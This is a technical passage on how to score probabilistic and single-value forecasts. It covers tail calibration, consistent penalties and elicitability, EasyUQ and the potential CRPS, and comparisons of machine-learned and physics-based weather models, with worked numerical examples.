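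Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Science Advances* in 2026, reporting that physics-based models outperform AI models at forecasting record-breaking extremes. They scored the raw forecasts only on occasions when a record had fallen, so their comparison is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. Models trained on squared error learn to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, so they rarely forecast extreme values and score poorly on a set of days that contains only extremes.

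A parallel study of 2022 records, co-authored by Zhang, tested this explanation. Scoring only the records that occurred favoured the physics-based model. With the threshold-weighted score, it was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The machine-learned models forecast records less often, so their errors were mostly misses, while the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms. The rankings differed mainly because of miscalibration.

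Zhang and colleagues' result implies that the raw output of the machine-learned models will contain fewer warnings of records, but once corrected, that output can provide at least as much information in most settings. The correction uses isotonic regression, which can give probability only to values in its training data. If it learns from past years, it therefore rules out a new record, whichever model supplies the forecast. For records, then, Biegert and colleagues measure a potential performance that their method could not achieve in real time.

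### What no score can detect

Even with unlimited data, expected scores are a poor way to evaluate a forecast's far tail, the part of the distribution beyond almost everything in the record. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper score with finite expectations, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

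Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. The forecaster reports the mixture M = (1 − λ)G + λF, with a small λ. The proof takes three steps:

1. If M were the truth, reporting M would be at least as good as reporting G, so S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M).
2. An expected score under M is a weighted average of the expected scores under G and F, which gives (1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, F) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, F).
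3. Propriety also gives S(M, F) ≥ S(F, F). Substituting this and rearranging yields

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The left side is the forecaster's loss from reporting M. The bracket is a fixed number, so this loss goes to zero as λ does. But M has the heavy tail of F for any positive λ, however small.

Suppose daily rainfall follows an exponential distribution with mean 5 mm, and F gives a probability of (1 + x/10)⁻² to more than x mm. A forecast that mixes the true distribution with F, giving F a weight of λ = 0.001, puts the probability of more than 100 mm in a day at 8 in a million, about 4,000 times the true value of 2 in a billion. Its expected CRPS is only 0.0000003 mm worse than the true distribution's 2.5 mm. The logarithmic score penalizes errors in the tail much more heavily, but its expected value differs by at most 0.001.

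Part of this difficulty comes from the data rather than the scores. A sample of 100 days from M contains no day from F about 90% of the time, so no method could reliably tell M from G using such a sample. The theorem also implies that a small difference in score is not evidence that two distributions have similar tails. Maxime Taillardat and colleagues had shown this for the weighted CRPS, and Brehmer and Strokorb extended it to all proper scores.

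Brehmer and Strokorb also prove that no scoring function gives the best expected score only to the true tail index, which measures how slowly the probability of exceeding a value declines as that value grows. They point out that people often want the tail index only to estimate a high quantile, such as the water level that a dike should withstand, and that scoring functions can evaluate quantile forecasts.

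### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, extend the negative result to whole classes of scores, so using many scores at once doesn't solve the problem. They propose checking the calibration of the tail directly. For a high threshold t, the check has two parts:

- **Occurrence.** The average forecast probability of exceeding t should match the frequency with which outcomes exceed it.
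- **Severity.** When the outcome y does exceed t, the value (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)) should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This is the probability integral transform for the part of the forecast above t.

Suppose the threshold is 22 °C and the outcome is 23 °C. For the normal forecast with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, the severity value is then (0.933 − 0.841)/0.159 = 0.58. A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold in the limit as the threshold t approaches the highest possible outcome.

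Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this. The unfocused forecaster in the first section, who mixes the ideal distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1, has a flat PIT histogram. Outcomes above 4 occur in 0.23% of the simulated rounds, but she gives them an average probability of 0.55%. Her forecasts are too high because the upward shifts add far more probability in the tail than the downward shifts remove.

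A forecaster can also pass only one part. Doubling every probability above t leaves the severity right but makes the occurrence wrong. Allen and colleagues construct the reverse case, in which the typical size of outcomes varies from day to day and the forecaster guesses each day's size independently of its true value. She is right on average about how often outcomes exceed t, but she understates how far very large outcomes go above it, because they tend to come on days with a large typical size, which she doesn't recognise.

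Unlike a score, the check shows whether a tail is too light or too heavy. It doesn't rank forecasters by how much they know, because a climatological forecast with the correct long-run distribution passes it, just as it passes the ordinary check. In practice, the evaluator must also stop at a finite threshold that enough observations exceed.

### Training for the tail

If a forecast model's tail is miscalibrated, its developers can try to correct it in training. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They corrected the UK Met Office's ensemble with three kinds of statistical model, from a simple linear one to a generative neural network. When trained on the CRPS alone, all three were miscalibrated for winds above 12.5 m/s,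 roughly the strongest 2.5%, so using a more flexible model didn't solve the problem.

They then added a second term to the loss, either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. The table shows the simplest model's results on later data, relative to training on the CRPS alone.

| Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
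|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for tail miscalibration | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.8% worse | 1.2% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.1% worse | 0.1% better |

The direct penalty improves the tail most but makes the rest of the forecast worse, and even the threshold-weighted score worsens. The weighted term achieves about two thirds of the improvement with almost no worsening of the CRPS, so it is the better choice unless tail calibration is the top priority. The 187% figure looks large partly because the original model had little overall miscalibration.

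The trade-off arises because the model can't represent the true distribution. If it could, that distribution would minimize both losses, and the added terms would not make the forecasts worse. Wessel and colleagues kept the ordinary CRPS in the loss because the weighted score alone doesn't measure anything below the threshold and may leave the model's parameters undetermined.

### Scoring only the largest values

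Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoid the theorem's limitation by scoring the distribution of ratios between large observations instead of the full forecast. They divide each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest. If the data are heavy-tailed with tail index γ, these ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a ratio above x is x^(−1/γ). A proper score can then compare the Pareto distributions that different models imply.

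If the four largest rainfall totals in a record are 200, 120, 90 and 80 mm, the ratios of the largest k = 3 totals to the fourth are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.125. The tail index with the best logarithmic score is the mean of the logarithms of these ratios, (0.92 + 0.41 + 0.12)/3 = 0.48. This is the Hill estimator, which is standard in the statistics of extremes. With this index, about 24% of totals above 80 mm would exceed 160 mm.

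The method can distinguish between tail indices because its threshold rises as the record grows, so the score depends on increasingly extreme data. However, the score is proper only for the tail. In the version that targets the index, two forecasts with the same index get the same score, even if they differ greatly elsewhere.

Choosing k is difficult because a small k leaves few data and a large k includes values outside the tail. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger recommend looking for a range of k over which the ranking is stable. They tested the method on simulated data and US car-insurance claims, not on weather. Their theory assumes independent outcomes from one distribution, whereas weather forecasts change every day. In their simulations, however, differences in scale had only a minor effect. The theory also requires a heavy tail with no upper limit, so the method may suit rainfall or flood losses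 but not a quantity with a physical maximum.

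## Scoring single-value regression predictions

Most regression models output a single number for each case, but a proper scoring rule needs a distribution. An evaluator can specify which summary of the distribution the number should be, such as the mean, and use a penalty that suits that summary. Alternatively, the evaluator can learn from past cases how outcomes vary around the predictions, turn each number into a distribution, and score that.

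### Saying what the number should be

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed what can go wrong when nobody states the target. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a very volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The statistician knows how the data arise and predicts each day's mean. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. The table gives their average penalties under four common error measures for a prediction x and an outcome y. The last row is for a forecaster who knows as much as the statistician and reports the number with the lowest expected penalty under each measure.

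| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error, \|x − y\|/y | Relative error, \|x − y\|/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best report for the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician scores worse than a constant prediction under three of the four measures because the mean is the best prediction only under squared error. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which in this simulation is 0.455 times the mean. Under relative error, the best prediction is 2.37 times the mean, and under percentage error it is as close to zero as possible.

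Percentage error favours low predictions because an underestimate can be off by at most 100%, while an overestimate can be off by any percentage. Suppose a shop is equally likely to sell 50 or 150 units. Predicting the mean, 100, gives an expected percentage error of 67%, while predicting 50 gives 33%. Gneiting cites four surveys of businesses in which between 9% and 52% of respondents used this measure.

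A functional is a summary of a distribution, such as its mean or median. A penalty S(x, y) is consistent for a functional if reporting that functional minimises the expected penalty, and strictly consistent if reporting any other number gives a higher expected penalty. Gneiting recommends that evaluators either name the functional and use a consistent penalty, or announce the penalty in advance. These options are equivalent, because every penalty is consistent for whatever report minimises its expected value.

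Squared error is not the only penalty that is consistent for the mean. Under mild conditions, Leonard Savage showed that these penalties are exactly the ones of the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

with a convex function φ. This is the height of the curve φ at y above its tangent at x, the same drawing as for event probabilities but turned upside down. The choice φ(x) = x² gives squared error. The choice φ(x) = −log x gives y/x − log(y/x) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to prediction and so suits positive quantities that vary over a wide range. The probability of an event is the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1, which is why the Brier score is a squared error.

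Evaluators sometimes give more weight to errors on large outcomes, which changes the best prediction. If the shop's evaluator multiplies each squared error by the number of units sold, y, the best prediction is the mean of y² divided by the mean of y, which is 125 instead of 100. The forecaster's dilemma arises in the same way, with a weight of 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for all others.

### Quantiles and intervals

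A shop that loses more from running out of stock than from having some left over needs a prediction of a high quantile of demand rather than the mean. The pinball loss from the quantile formula for the CRPS scores predictions of the α-quantile. It equals α times the absolute error when the outcome is above the prediction and 1 − α times the absolute error when it is below.

Raising the prediction x slightly increases the pinball loss at a rate of 1 − α if the outcome is below x, which has probability F(x), and reduces it at a rate of α if the outcome is above x. The expected loss is lowest when these effects balance, so that (1 − α)F(x) = α(1 − F(x)), which simplifies to F(x) = α. If a missing unit of stock costs nine times as much as a surplus one, the best stock level is therefore the 90% quantile of demand. At α = 0.5 the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so absolute error is consistent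 for the median.

Squaring the distances in the pinball loss gives a loss for scoring predictions of expectiles, another family of functionals. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that the mean is the expectile at level 1/2.

Many regression models also report an interval. A central 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which for an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α is

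interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the interval,

where the distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome. For a normal forecast with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, the 80% interval runs from 17.44 to 22.56 °C and is 5.13 °C wide. If 23 °C occurs, the outcome lies 0.44 °C outside, and the score is 5.13 + 10 × 0.44 = 9.5 °C. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two endpoints, so honest quantiles minimise its expected value.

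Checking only whether 80% of the outcomes fall inside the intervals is not enough. A forecaster could issue an interval from −100 to 100 °C on four days out of five and a single point on the fifth, and cover 80% of the outcomes without knowing anything about the weather. Her average interval score would be at least 160 °C, compared with 7.0 °C for an honest forecaster in the example.

The same problem occurs in finance. In *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk*, Cai, Haugh and Li (2026) predict intervals for a portfolio's next-day gain or loss under various market shocks. They warn that intervals with the right average coverage can still contain too few of the outcomes in extreme scenarios, where losses may be largest. They use interval scores in their evaluation.

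### Why the variance has no score of its own

A functional is elicitable if a strictly consistent penalty for it exists. The mean, quantiles and expectiles are elicitable, but the variance isn't.

No strictly consistent penalty exists for forecasts of variance alone. Suppose one forecaster is certain that tomorrow's maximum temperature will be 10 °C, and another is certain that it will be 20 °C. Both should report a variance of 0, so under a strictly consistent penalty, 0 would have the lowest expected penalty for each of them. A third forecaster thinks the two outcomes equally likely, so her expected penalty for any report is the average of the other two forecasters' expected penalties for that report. Her expected penalty would therefore also be lowest at 0, but her variance is 25 °C².

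If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable functional, every mixture of them must have that value too, a general condition that Gneiting credits to the economist Kent Osband. Gneiting proved that the conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst outcomes and a popular measure of financial risk, isn't elicitable either. He left open whether the mode, the most likely value, is elicitable. *Forecast evaluation II* (Thorarinsdottir, 2021) lists it as not elicitable, citing a 2014 paper by Heinrich.

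An evaluator can still score the variance by asking for the mean as well. The means of y and y² are elicitable because they are expectations, and they can be converted to the mean and variance and back. One-to-one transformations like this preserve elicitability, as *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) explains, so the mean and variance are elicitable as a pair. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which Ferro corrected for observation error, scores this pair. The argument against the variance no longer applies, because the two certain forecasters now give different reports, (10, 0) and (20, 0). Similarly, evaluators can score the average of the worst outcomes together with the quantile where those outcomes begin.

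### The scoring rule behind each penalty

Every consistent penalty also defines a proper scoring rule for full distributions. The evaluator takes the functional of the predictive distribution, such as its mean, and applies the penalty to that number. A forecaster who reports her true distribution also reports its mean, so she can't expect to do better with any other report.

The rule is not strictly proper because it scores only that functional of the forecast distribution. If 23 °C occurs, a normal forecast with mean 20 °C gets a squared error of 9 whether its standard deviation is 2 or 10 °C. For a yes-or-no event, the median of a 70% forecast of rain is "rain", so the total absolute error of the median is the number of wrong yes-or-no forecasts. Combining the pinball losses of all quantiles gives the CRPS, which is strictly proper.

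### Splitting R² into calibration and discrimination

Single-value predictions can be calibrated too. If the target is the mean, the outcomes should average 20 °C over the days with a prediction of 20 °C. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, extend this idea to quantiles and other functionals. They recalibrate the predictions with isotonic regression and split the mean score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, as earlier sections did for probabilities. From the three parts they define

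R* = (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty.

The mean score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, so R* equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean score to the uncertainty. R* is therefore the skill relative to the best constant prediction.

Suppose a model predicts 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 °C on five days, and the outcomes are 12, 15, 11, 14 and 18 °C. The best constant prediction is the mean outcome, 14 °C, and its mean squared error, 6.0, is the uncertainty. Isotonic regression averages the outcomes 15 and 11, because the outcome falls there while the prediction rises, and gives the recalibrated predictions 12, 13, 13, 14 and 18 °C. Their mean squared error is 1.6, so the discrimination is 6.0 − 1.6 = 4.4. The model's own mean squared error is 5.2, so the miscalibration is 5.2 − 1.6 = 3.6.

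| Predictions | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Discrimination | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued | 5.20 | 3.60 | 4.40 | 0.13 |
| After a straight-line correction, 6.3 + 0.55x | 3.58 | 1.98 | 4.40 | 0.40 |

The straight line is the least-squares fit to the five days, and its R* of 0.40 is the usual R² of that regression. The correction reduces the miscalibration but doesn't change the discrimination, because it keeps the predictions in the same order. For quantile regression with the pinball loss, R* likewise equals an existing measure, R¹.

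On the data used to fit a model, R* lies between 0 and 1 under modest conditions, because the fitted model could have been a constant prediction. On new data, R* is negative when miscalibration exceeds discrimination.

Gneiting and Resin compare two sets of predictions of the logarithm of a butterfly population's size. One came from a null model, a basic benchmark, and the other from ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. Both sets were well calibrated, but the ridge regression predictions discriminated considerably better between large and small populations.

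### Turning numbers into distributions

Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022), in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, turn each single-value prediction into a probability distribution using only the model's past predictions and their outcomes, without access to the model or its inputs. Their method is the simplest case of isotonic distributional regression (IDR), which Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019) developed. It assumes only that when the prediction is higher, the outcome has an equal or higher chance of exceeding any threshold.

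For the same five days, the method works as follows:

1. Sort the days by prediction.
2. Choose a threshold, such as 14 °C. Mark each day 1 if the outcome was at or below it and 0 if it was above.
3. By the assumption, the chance of staying at or below the threshold can't rise as the prediction rises. Wherever the marks break this rule, merge neighbouring days and use their average.
4. Repeat for every threshold at which an outcome occurred. Each day's row then contains its CDF.

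The table shows the marks and, after the arrow, the fitted probabilities.

| Prediction | Outcome | ≤ 11 °C | ≤ 12 °C | ≤ 14 °C | ≤ 15 °C | ≤ 18 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 12 °C | 0 → 1/3 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 12 °C | 15 °C | 0 → 1/3 | 0 → 1/2 | 0 → 2/3 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 14 °C | 11 °C | 1 → 1/3 | 1 → 1/2 | 1 → 2/3 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 16 °C | 14 °C | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2/3 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
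| 18 °C | 18 °C | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

At 14 °C, for example, the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. The second mark is lower than the third and fourth, so the method gives all three days their average mark, 2/3. The row for a prediction of 12 °C has probabilities of 1/3 for 11 °C, 1/6 each for 12 °C and 14 °C, and 1/3 for 15 °C. For a new prediction of 15 °C, the method averages the rows for 14 °C and 16 °C, which gives a probability of 1/4 for 12 °C or less.

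Each column of the table is an ordinary isotonic regression for one event, so its probabilities have the best Brier score the assumption allows. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores, so the table also has the best CRPS under that assumption. Henzi and colleagues prove that this solution is unique and also optimal under the pinball loss at every level and under threshold-weighted versions of the CRPS. Other methods give different distributions depending on the score they minimise.

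The logarithmic score is an exception because the fitted distributions assign probability only to values that have already occurred. Walz and colleagues therefore offer a smoothed version of the distributions, which spreads each probability over nearby values.

The assumption fails if the spread of the outcomes changes much with the prediction. For example, if a model predicts higher profits for riskier firms, a firm with a high prediction may be more likely to make a large loss than one with a modest prediction. Walz and colleagues argue that such violations are usually minor, and that imposing the order improves the estimates as long as the violation is modest. If the order holds, the average squared error of the estimated CDFs shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/3) with n cases, according to *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025), so this bound falls to a quarter with eight times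 the data.

Walz and colleagues tested the method on ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, a single run of its weather model on a fine grid. They fitted the distributions on earlier years and scored them on later ones, for temperature about 1.5 km above the ground worldwide and for daily rain at Frankfurt Airport. The table gives the mean CRPS, which for the single run equals the mean absolute error.

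| Forecast | Temperature, 3 days ahead (°C) | Rain, 1 day ahead (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.998 | 1.125 |
| Single run with conformal prediction | 0.731 | 0.850 |
| Single run with EasyUQ | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.696 | 0.752 |

In the version the researchers used, conformal prediction adds the past errors of a straight-line fit to each new prediction, so all its distributions have nearly the same shape. That suits temperature, but rain is much more uncertain on some days than on others. The method also gives probability to negative rainfall, which the researchers had to move to zero. EasyUQ adapts the shape of the distribution to the prediction. It beat the ensemble on rain one and two days ahead, largely because the ensemble's values describe grid boxes and the observations come from a single station. An ensemble takes 10 to 15 times as much computing power as a single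 run.

The method also works on neural networks for other regression tasks. On ten standard data sets, such as the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant, the smoothed version had a better mean logarithmic score on seven than deep ensembles, an established method in which several networks each predict a distribution from the original inputs. In three of those seven data sets, the outcomes take only a few distinct values, so narrow spikes of density can improve the score.

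### The potential CRPS

Naming a functional is better when every forecaster can aim for it, but that isn't always possible. Most machine-learned weather models that issue a single forecast are trained to minimise squared error or a similar loss. Physics-based models don't minimise any particular loss, so ranking by squared error may favour the machine-learned ones. Gneiting and colleagues therefore apply the same correction to every model's output before scoring it. They fit EasyUQ to each model's predictions on the evaluation data itself, then calculate the mean CRPS of the fitted distributions, which is called the potential CRPS.

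For the five days above, the fitted distributions score 0.11, 1.06, 1.06, 0.11 and 0 °C, so the potential CRPS is 0.47 °C. The raw predictions have a mean absolute error of 2.0 °C. Forecasting the distribution of all five outcomes every day gives a CRPS of 1.36 °C, the highest value the potential CRPS can take on these data. The model's potential skill is therefore 1 − 0.47/1.36 = 0.66.

EasyUQ uses only the order of the predictions, so any change that preserves their order leaves the potential CRPS unchanged. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated cases. In each case, a weather state between 0 and 10 determined the distribution of the outcome, which shifted upwards as the state rose. Four models were given the state but output different numbers.

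| Model reports | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Pinball loss at 90% | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| The mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| The median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| The 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

The mean, the median and the 90% quantile each score best under the matching penalty, but all four models' predictions contain the same information and have the same potential CRPS. When the researchers used the same numbers to predict the square of the outcome, the 90% quantile scored best under all three penalties, only because it was the largest. The potential CRPS was again equal for all four models, at 118.

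### Results for weather models

Gneiting and colleagues then compared the machine-learned models GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution model, using 2020 forecasts of air pressure, wind speed and near-surface temperature one to ten days ahead. When all three models started from ECMWF's operational analysis (its estimate of the current weather) and were scored against that same analysis, GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for every variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally scored better than ECMWF's model on pressure and wind speed but worse on temperature.

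They also examined versions of the two machine-learned models that start from the ERA5 reanalysis. For pressure and wind, the ranking was generally the same whether ERA5 or the operational analysis served as the truth. For temperature, the ranking depended on which was used, and the differences were not significant at very many places. ERA5 uses observations from several hours after the time it describes, which may help a model that starts from it, especially with temperature. The versions that started from ERA5 did better when scored against ERA5, most clearly for GraphCast's one-day temperature forecasts, but neither group was consistently ahead when scored against the operational analysis.

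The potential CRPS of the high-resolution model was also close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble, grid point by grid point, though it was slightly too optimistic one day ahead and too pessimistic seven and ten days ahead. The scores are close because two errors roughly cancel. EasyUQ fits its distributions to the same outcomes it is scored on, which makes the score too good, but a single run lacks information that a real ensemble has about the coming weather, which makes the score worse. That information matters more as the lead time grows. Because the scores are close, developers can use the potential CRPS to estimate how good an ensemble based on their model might be before they build one, but the evidence comes from one forecasting system and three variables.

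### Limits of the potential CRPS

Fitting on the evaluation data means that no model can have negative potential skill, because a constant distribution always satisfies the order constraint. Even predictions unrelated to the outcomes therefore appear to have some skill. If they are all different, their expected potential skill is (Hₙ − 1)/(n − 1), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. That is 0.32 for 5 cases, 0.04 for 100 and 0.008 for 730, roughly the number of forecasts that Gneiting and colleagues had at each grid point. Competing models gain similar amounts, so the effect distorts claims of skill more than it distorts rankings. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the method for data sets of hundreds to a few thousand cases. For larger sets, the score is slow to compute unless the evaluator averages fits to smaller samples.

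The potential CRPS also ignores miscalibration. A model that is 5 °C too warm every day gets the same value as an otherwise identical model without that error, although anyone who uses its forecasts uncorrected will be misled.

Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, adapt the method to deal with both problems in a study of African rainfall. They fit IDR on different blocks of data from those they score, and they report separately how much the correction improves each model's CRPS. They also apply it to ensembles, so that GraphCast can be compared fairly with GenCast, FGN and ECMWF's ensemble. The machine-learned models improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a median of about 5%. They were better in wet regions, while ECMWF's ensemble was better in dry, high areas. GraphCast came close to FGN over the years they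 had in common, though FGN was significantly better at longer lead times. The machine-learned models had an advantage because their developers tuned them on data from some of the test years.

### Lagged ensembles

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, convert single forecasts into distributions without any statistical fitting. For a given date, they collect nine forecasts from the same model, started at 12-hour intervals from two days before the nominal start to two days after it, and score them as an ensemble. This method can't be used to issue real-time forecasts, because some members start in the future. Those members also have shorter lead times, which makes every model look better than it is. This matters less when comparing models on past data, because it affects all of them.

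Over ten months of 2018, GraphCast had a lower squared error than Pangu-Weather, and the gap widened at longer lead times. But the lagged ensembles of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's high-resolution model had almost the same CRPS. Brenowitz and colleagues attribute this to GraphCast's training, which penalises errors over several successive steps. A model can reduce those errors by smoothing out details it can't predict, but its runs then differ too little from one another. Because smoothing lowers squared error, a realistic single run has a higher squared error at long range than a smoothed forecast. Even with a perfect model, the single run's root mean squared error eventually reaches √2 times that of the ensemble mean.

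Biegert and colleagues list other ways to make an ensemble from single forecasts, such as pooling neighbouring grid points or perturbing the starting state. They prefer EasyUQ because it has no settings to choose. Gneiting and colleagues add that EasyUQ tracks the operational ensemble's CRPS much more closely than lagged ensembles do, because it uses no forecasts with shorter lead times.

EasyUQ removes only part of the advantage of smoothing. Suppose a temperature is the sum of a predictable part with variance 3 and unpredictable noise with variance 1. A smooth model outputs the predictable part, and its potential CRPS is 0.56. A realistic model adds random noise with the same variance as the real noise, so that its maps look like real weather. Its potential CRPS is 0.75, because EasyUQ can't separate the added noise from the predictable part. An ensemble of many runs of the realistic model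 would score 0.56, but an ensemble of the smooth model's runs would have no spread and would score 0.80, its mean absolute error.

The potential CRPS measures how much a user can learn from one corrected run, so it suits a forecasting office that receives only that run. Lagged ensembles are more useful to a developer who wants to build an ensemble from the model, because they show how its runs vary, which the potential CRPS does not measure.

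## Scoring regression models that predict distributions

Distributional regression predicts the whole distribution of a response given the inputs. EasyUQ first takes a finished single-value prediction, then turns it into a distribution. Other methods learn the distribution directly from the inputs by minimising a proper score. Evaluators also use proper scores to compare the fitted models, and the same theorem justifies both uses.

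Suppose a model assigns a predictive distribution P_x for the response Y to each input x. The model's average score is the mean of S(P_X, Y) over input-response pairs (X, Y). As Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem, S is proper if and only if, for every possible relationship between X and Y, this average is smallest when P_x is the true distribution of Y given X = x. S is strictly proper if and only if no other model does as well, ignoring inputs that occur with probability zero.

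For one direction of the proof, fix an input x and call the true distribution of its responses Q_x. Propriety says that no other distribution has a better expected score for those responses. Averaging over inputs preserves this, and the average score splits into

E[S(P_X, Y)] = E[H(Q_X)] + E[d(P_X, Q_X)],

where H is the entropy of the score and d its divergence. The first term depends only on which inputs are available, so no model can reduce it. The second is zero for the true conditional distributions. For the other direction, take an input that never varies. The theorem's condition then becomes the definition of propriety. An improper score will therefore favour a wrong model in some regression problem, however much data there is.

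### Two models with the same squared error

Suppose that all responses are normal with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in half of the cases and 3 in the other half, and the inputs show which half a case belongs to. Model A predicts the correct distribution for each case. Model B always predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.236, the standard deviation of all the responses together.

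| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | 2.236 | 2.236 |
| Expected CRPS | 1.128 | 1.208 |
| Expected logarithmic score | 1.97 | 2.22 |
| Outcomes inside the central 90% intervals | 90% | 89% |

The RMSE depends only on the predicted means, so it can't distinguish the models. The overall coverage hardly distinguishes them either, because B's intervals contain almost every response in the first half and only 78% in the second, and these errors cancel. A does better on both proper scores. A model without the input that separates the halves could reach a CRPS of 1.195 at best, by predicting an equal mixture of the two normal distributions, so most of A's lead comes from using that input.

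Fitted models show the same pattern. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, simulated a response whose mean decreases and log-variance increases with an input x. He fitted three models to 20 points and scored them on 2,000 new points using squared error and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses the predicted mean and variance.

| Model | Squared error | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
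|---|---|---|
| Constant mean and variance | 8.29 | 6.35 |
| Mean changes with x, constant variance | 7.39 | 4.82 |
| Mean and variance change with x | 6.99 | 1.51 |
| The true model | 6.68 | 1.08 |

Letting the variance change improves the squared error by only 5%. It improves the other score by 3.3, which for normal forecasts means that the model with changing variance assigned a typical response about five times the density that the other model did. Part of the gap comes from extrapolation, since the new points covered a range of x twice as wide as the 20 points used for fitting.

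### Fitting a regression by minimum CRPS

The theorem extends Gneiting and Raftery's recipe for fitting models to regression. Choose a family of conditional distributions with parameters θ, and pick the parameters with the best mean score on the n available pairs:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σⱼ S(P_θ,xⱼ, yⱼ)

Weather forecasters were the first to use the CRPS in this way. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Gneiting and colleagues did so in a 2005 paper on correcting ensembles. In the simplest form of their model, the temperature has a normal distribution with mean a + b × (ensemble mean) and variance c + d × (ensemble variance). The CRPS of a normal forecast has an exact formula, so a computer can search for the values of a, b, c and d that minimise the average CRPS over past days. If these are a = 1, b = 0.9, c = 1 and d = 0.75, an ensemble with mean 20 °C and variance 4 becomes a normal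 forecast with mean 19 °C and variance 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.

Nothing in this recipe is specific to weather. The inputs could describe a house and the response could be its price. What differs between methods is how freely the predicted distribution may vary with the inputs:

- Quantile regression, which dates from 1978, fits each quantile separately with the pinball loss. The separate fits can contradict each other, for example by putting the 80% quantile above the 90% quantile for some inputs. Minimising the score of a whole distribution fits all levels at once.
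- Isotonic distributional regression, the method behind EasyUQ, assumes no formula for the distribution and minimises the CRPS under an ordering constraint.
- Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which reduces the loss that the earlier ones left. Programs such as XGBoostLSS and NGBoost use it to predict the parameters of a chosen distribution instead of a single number.
- Neural networks can output the parameters of a mixture of normal distributions, the probabilities of many narrow bins, or a list of quantiles.

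A network can also turn random numbers into samples of possible outcomes, as the machine-learned weather ensembles do. The CRPS can be computed from these samples alone, whereas the logarithmic score requires a density, which such a network doesn't supply. Computing the CRPS by comparing every pair of M samples takes about M² steps, but Waghmare and Ziegel give an equivalent formula that uses sorted samples and takes only about M log M steps.

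Kent and Turner (2026), in *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition*, train a network of this kind on physical systems such as the swirls that form behind an obstacle in a flow. The network learns a change of variables in which the system evolves almost linearly, which makes the result easier to interpret. Over the time span used in training, its forecasts were about as good as those of a deep ensemble and took less computation. The spread of the samples matched the size of the errors over that span in several experiments, but it was sometimes too small or too large on longer forecasts and noisy data.

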